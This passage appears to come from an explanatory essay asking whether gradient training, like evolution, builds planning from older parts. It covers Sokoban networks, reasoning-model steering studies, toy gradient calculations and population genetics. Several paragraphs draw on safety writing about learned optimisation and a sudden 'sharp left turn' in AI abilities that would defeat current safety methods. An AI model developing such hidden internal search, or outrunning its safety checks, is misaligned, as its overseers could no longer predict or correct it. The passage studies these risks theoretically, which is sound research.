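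Researchers could use the saved copies of Sokoban networks to check whether planning develops there in a similar order. They could look in each copy for the connections that represent where moves lead, those that spread negative activity back from walls, and those that choose between routes. If the connections that represent where moves lead appeared first and already helped the network place nearby boxes, planning would have grown from a part with an earlier use. If all three strengthened together, training would have built them as a set.

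## Where the comparison between evolution and gradient training holds and fails

The Sokoban networks show that gradient training can produce planning, but they didn't get it by joining older parts. Someone who accepts the assembly claim about brains might still expect other networks to plan that way, and could argue for it by analogy:

1. Evolution kept circuits for prediction and valuation because each helped animals separately.
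2. Connecting the circuits took only a small change.
3. Every increase in the strength of the connection improved the animal's choices.
4. Gradient training meets the same conditions.
5. So gradient training can also assemble planning from older parts.

The conclusion is only that gradient training can produce planning. Even if every premise is true, training may reduce a network's error in an easier way, such as by storing a good answer for each situation the network encounters.

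### Parts with earlier uses

Evidence from lampreys and goldfish makes it likely that early vertebrates already had both a valuation circuit and a map. But the first premise is wrong even for brains if Cisek is right that the two began as one feeding loop.

Whether a part of a network has an earlier use depends on the training task. If a network trains from the start on a single task, training rewards a world model only once it improves the network's output on that task, unless people reward the world model separately, as they did in the maze network with the built-in simulator. Language models are a closer parallel to evolution. A *base model* learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, which rewards many abilities. Developers then often train it further to solve problems by reasoning at length in writing, which produces a *thinking model*.

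Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured how much this further training adds. They compared nine base models with their thinking versions. They sorted the sentences of each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a pattern of activity that pushed the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the thinking model's activity determined when to add each pattern.

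For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models on three sets of maths problems. If a base model solved 40% of the problems and its thinking version solved 80%, such a hybrid would solve about 70%. The researchers had to add a pattern at only about 5 to 12% of the pieces of text. For four models trained to imitate another model's written solutions, a method called *distillation*, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

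The reinforcement learning result is good evidence that a small change can make old abilities much more useful. The contrast with distillation is less secure, because all four models trained purely by reinforcement learning came from one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and something else about that family might explain the difference. The base models were also trained on a great deal of text in which people reason and plan, so they may have learned these abilities already joined together rather than as separate parts.

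Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked more closely at *backtracking*, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. They studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a thinking version made by distillation. They used the base model's activity to extract a pattern that tends to occur shortly before the thinking model backtracks. Adding this pattern made the thinking model backtrack more but had no such effect on the base model.

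This result is compatible with the finding that distillation installs new abilities, though the two seem to conflict. The base model may already contain the signal but lack a circuit that responds to it by backtracking. If so, adding the signal to the base model would do nothing, and a hybrid built from that model would recover little. That would be a small case of exaptation, in which an old signal gains a new effect. But the evidence comes from a single model, and Ward and colleagues found that the pattern was often present without backtracking, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

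### When a connection starts to grow

A toy calculation shows why ready-made parts could matter to gradient training. The numbers are purely an illustration. Suppose a network's output is

y = c + g·p

where c is the habitual answer, p is the planner's contribution, and g is the strength of the connection from the planner to the output. The error is (y − t)², where t is the right answer. Let t = 1 and c = 0.4, and start with no connection, so g = 0 and the error is 0.36. The slope of the error with respect to g is

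2(y − t)p = 2(0.4 − 1)p = −1.2p

If a ready-made planner gives p = 1, the slope is −1.2, so raising g reduces the error and training strengthens the connection. If there is no planner and p = 0, the slope is zero. The slope on each of the planner's own weights contains g as a factor, so it is also zero while g = 0. Training therefore won't build the connection, which has no useful output to carry, or the planner, whose output has no effect. Training avoids this stall when it can use parts already trained for another purpose.

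Networks normally start from small random weights, though, which are rarely exactly zero. If g and p both start at 0.01, both slopes are −0.012, so training can begin, but slowly. The delay grows when the planner has several missing parts. Suppose planning needs both a world model, m, and valuation, v, so that p = m·v. In the table, ready-made parts stay fixed at 1, everything else starts at 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.1.

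| Ready-made parts | Training steps until y reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|
| World model and valuation | 5 |
| World model only | 41 |
| None | about 830 |

Random weights therefore turn the stall into a delay, which can be long. The table leaves out the training that the ready-made parts needed, which could easily exceed 830 steps. Common training methods also shorten the delay. Adam, for example, divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its slopes, so a weight with a tiny but steady slope can move almost as fast as one with a steep slope. This helps less when the slope varies so much between examples that noise hides the useful part.

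A real network also has many possible connections instead of one, and some may carry useful signals by chance, much as random clusters of model neurons produced preplay without learning. So the calculation gives no reason to think training needs older parts, and only a modest reason to think they would speed it up.

Increasing g doesn't always help. With p = 1, the error falls until g reaches 0.6 and then rises, and at g = 1.2 it is back to 0.36. A planner that is often wrong may not gain any influence. Suppose the planner always contributes 1, but the right answer is 1 in some situations and 0 in others. The slope of the error with respect to g is −1.2 in the first case and 2(0.4 − 0) = 0.8 in the second. Training strengthens the connection only if the right answer is 1 in more than 40% of situations. A poor planner could do better if the network used it selectively, but the network would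 have to learn when to do so.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a more general version of the stall, which applies to both gradient descent and genetic algorithms. Nearly every training method searches locally, trying small changes to what it already has, so it can reach a planning algorithm only if performance mostly improves along the way. They suspect that much of the algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves. The assembly claim offers a way around this problem, because parts that have other uses can improve before they contribute to planning.

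### Mutation compared with a gradient

Mathematics gives some support to the premise that gradient training meets the same conditions as evolution. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a method that changes a network's weights without calculating a gradient. It adds a small random number, or mutation, to every weight and keeps the change if the error falls. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep the change. They proved that for very small mutations, this procedure amounts to gradient descent with random noise and a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

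The connection from the ready-made planner shows why. Suppose each mutation raises or lowers g by 0.01, with equal probability, and β = 10. A rise reduces the error by about 0.012, so the method always keeps it. A fall increases the error by about 0.012, so the method keeps it 89% of the time. On average, g rises by about 0.0006 per mutation. Gradient descent raises g by the same amount per step, because the learning rate is 10 × 0.01²/2 = 0.0005, the error falls by about 1.2 per unit of g, and 0.0005 × 1.2 = 0.0006.

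In simulations with networks of 90 and 7,489 weights, the average of many evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. The two diverge when mutations are large. The comparison also doesn't cover populations whose members interact or mutations that change a network's layout, and biological evolution involves both.

Large mutations can get evolution past the stall. If g and p are both zero, gradient descent stays there, even if it uses a random selection of examples at each step, because the slope is zero on every example. A mutation that happened to set both to 0.5 would give y = 0.65 and reduce the error from 0.36 to about 0.12, so selection would favour it. While g = 0, changes to p don't affect survival, so p can also drift until it happens to reach a useful value. Such lucky changes become much rarer as more weights have to change together.

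Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Whitelam and colleagues' result "scientifically inert" for biologists, because its rule for keeping mutations comes from physics and not from population genetics. Grimmer finds a better link in an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

change in average trait = G × slope of log average fitness

G is the amount of heritable variation in the trait, and it acts like a learning rate. If animals with a slightly stronger connection leave more offspring, the average strength rises. If every animal has g = 0, then G is zero and the average doesn't change, no matter how much a connection would help. Selection needs mutation to supply variation first, whereas gradient descent can follow a slope without trying any alternatives.

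Grimmer derives several standard training methods from population genetics, if they include the right kind of random drift. But the derivation assumes asexual reproduction and traits that vary continuously. Nearly all vertebrates reproduce sexually, which breaks up combinations of genes. Suppose a neural connection works only with two new gene variants on different chromosomes, and a parent has one copy of each. If its mate has neither, only a quarter of their young will inherit both. Gradient training avoids this problem because it keeps all the weights together from one step to the next.

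*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent on random samples of data as a form of cumulative selection. One objection is that gradient descent biases its changes towards improvement, whereas mutations are random. The paper's response is a comparison with selective breeding, in which people control how the next generation varies, though biologists wouldn't call selective breeding natural selection. This only partly answers the objection, because a breeder can choose which dogs mate but has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight.

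The similarity between evolution and gradient training is therefore fairly narrow. Both can strengthen a connection gradually if small increases help, and both have trouble if nothing improves until several parts are in place.

### Changing a genome and changing a weight

Selection acts on whole animals, so an animal with a slightly better link between map and value can still die of an infection before it breeds. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a new mutation that raises an animal's expected number of surviving young by 1% disappears about 98% of the time. But gradient training calculates a separate slope for every weight. If each of 1,000 units in one part of a network connects to each of 1,000 units in another, there are a million weights, and training can calculate all million slopes with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

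Genes also specify a brain only indirectly. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, explain that a genome encodes processes that cells carry out as the animal grows, rather than a description of the finished animal. Some genes control when and where many others are active. When researchers changed the regulation of eye development in fruit flies, fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the wings. A small genetic change can therefore reuse a whole developmental programme, which supports the premise that a new connection could have been a small change. But the experiment doesn't show that the reused part will work in its new place, since an eye on a wing is of little use to a fly that can't make sense of its signals.

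Development can fill in some details that genes don't specify. When a limb grows, other tissues form around the bones in response to signals from them, so a change in the skeleton doesn't require a separate mutation for every tissue. Young brains similarly produce too many connections and then lose the weaker ones. If the fibres between the map and value circuits develop this way, genes may have needed to specify only a rough route for them. Gradient training has no such stage. The designers decide which units can connect, and the gradient adjusts each connection's strength.

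Hubinger and colleagues describe the genome as an "information funnel". The genome can't specify every detail of a brain, so selection may favour compact general methods, such as search, over long lists of responses. In a maze with ten two-way forks, for instance, one search method can replace a stored route for each possible goal. Gradient training sets the weights directly, so a network with enough weights can store more answers and has less need to search. This difference matters because evolution could have produced planning under a pressure for compactness that is weaker in a large network. A network can still face similar pressure if it encounters far more situations than it can store answers for.

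Evolution can also copy a part and modify the copy while the original keeps working. The proposed spread of similar modules through the basal ganglia would be an example, and Erden and Faltings point to repeated structures throughout the body. Gradient training on a new task, by contrast, tends to overwrite what a network learned before, because the new error measure doesn't include performance on the old task. In the toy network, suppose p = 1 is ideal for the planner's original job, and training can now change both g and p. As the connection grows, p also rises, to about 1.12 when the error reaches zero, so the planner does its original job slightly worse.

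People can prevent this overwriting by freezing the old part, copying it before training, or continuing to reward its original job. Erden and Faltings object that one common method, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, needs more memory as tasks accumulate. But the assembly argument requires only that a language model start further training with useful parts, not that it keep every old ability intact. The overwriting matters more for anyone tracing where a planner came from, because the parts may no longer resemble what they were before.

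The last difference is that a brain has to grow and feed its fibres, and an animal that stops to plan loses time. Suppose the toy network had a similar penalty of k for each unit of a connection's strength. The slope at g = 0 would become −1.2 + k, so with k = 1.5 the connection would never begin to grow. The penalty that engineers usually put on large weights is proportional to g², so its slope is zero at g = 0 and it can't stop a useful connection from starting to grow.

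Planning also delays many networks less than it delays animals, because these networks do the same amount of computation for each output whether or not they plan. But a limit on that computation can still discourage planning. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on running time would make training favour ready-made rules of thumb over search. They also think networks that can store intermediate results, such as recurrent ones, are more likely to learn to search. The Sokoban network fits this, since it is recurrent and even learned to move in circles to gain time.

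### Evolution as a guide to machine learning

These differences are part of a wider dispute about whether we can learn anything about AI from evolution. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to show that one search process can produce another. Evolution searched for animals that left more descendants, and it produced human brains that search for ways to achieve their own goals. The researchers offer the comparison as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen, but they warn that it would not hold up under close scrutiny.

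Most of their case doesn't depend on it anyway. In a simple model, training has a total amount of search P to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. It can divide all of P among them, or spend an amount f on building a planner that contributes x in every situation. The search available for each situation is then

(P − f)/N + x

With the invented values P = 1,000, f = 500 and x = 20, the total for each of 10 kinds of situation is 100 without a planner and 70 with one. For each of 100 kinds, the totals are 10 and 25. The planner becomes worthwhile above 25 kinds, or above 5 if ready-made parts reduce f to 100. In this model, older parts therefore make planning worthwhile in less varied surroundings. The model also assumes that situations have nothing in common, which exaggerates the advantage of planning, since a good habit often works in many places.

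Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that evolution is a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities that would make current safety methods fail. People sometimes support the prediction by pointing to how quickly humans overtook other animals. Pope replies that animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Human abilities took off when culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. AI training already keeps its progress from step to step, so it can't produce a similar jump by starting to do so.

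This is a strong objection to predicting a jump from human history alone. It weakens the argument about planning much less, because that argument doesn't depend on how fast evolution worked or how much learning was lost. Pope's rule is that we shouldn't reason from evolution when we understand the mechanism and it doesn't apply to AI, so the comparison is legitimate where the mechanism does apply. In the case of planning, both selection and gradient training tend to strengthen the connection between a useful planner and behaviour when that connection is weak.

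Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, objects to comparing evolution with gradient training. He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, an animal's learning with the training of a network, and the adult animal with the trained network. He thinks people will themselves design the learning methods for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks. In his view, these methods are fairly simple but take so much computation to run that an automated search for them is impractical. An image classifier, by contrast, takes little computation to run but is too complicated to write by hand.

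Under Byrnes's comparison, if evolution joined map and value through the genome, the closest parallel is an engineer connecting two modules, as in the grid-cell planner. Gradient training would then correspond to a rat learning to use fibres it already has. The biological evidence would suggest that engineers can get planning by joining parts, but it would be weak evidence about whether training can find the connection by itself. The comparison fits networks with fixed modules better than it fits large language models. Designers give a language model a very general structure, and training determines most of what its parts do, so the gradient does some of what the genome did in animals.

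Other disagreements depend on what people want the comparison to show. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. That is a serious problem for anyone comparing evolution's "goal" with human motives, but not for the assembly claim, which requires only that useful variants spread. One speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* accepts that natural selection and gradient descent differ but considers the differences irrelevant to his point that human motives contain no concept of genetic fitness. The differences are harder to set aside in an argument about planning, because the genome's limited capacity and evolution's ability to copy circuits both affect how likely planning is to grow from older parts.

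An experiment could combine evolution and gradient training. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes a method that uses a genetic algorithm and gradient descent in separate steps. The networks learn by gradient descent but don't pass on their learned weights, so only what the genetic algorithm selects can accumulate across generations. Researchers could give such networks a map already useful for tracking position and a valuation module already useful for choosing between visible foods, then let the genetic algorithm select for or against connections between them. If connections spread only after both modules worked, that would support the assembly claim's account of how selection could produce planning. Selection would have a smaller role if gradient descent formed equally good connections within a single generation.
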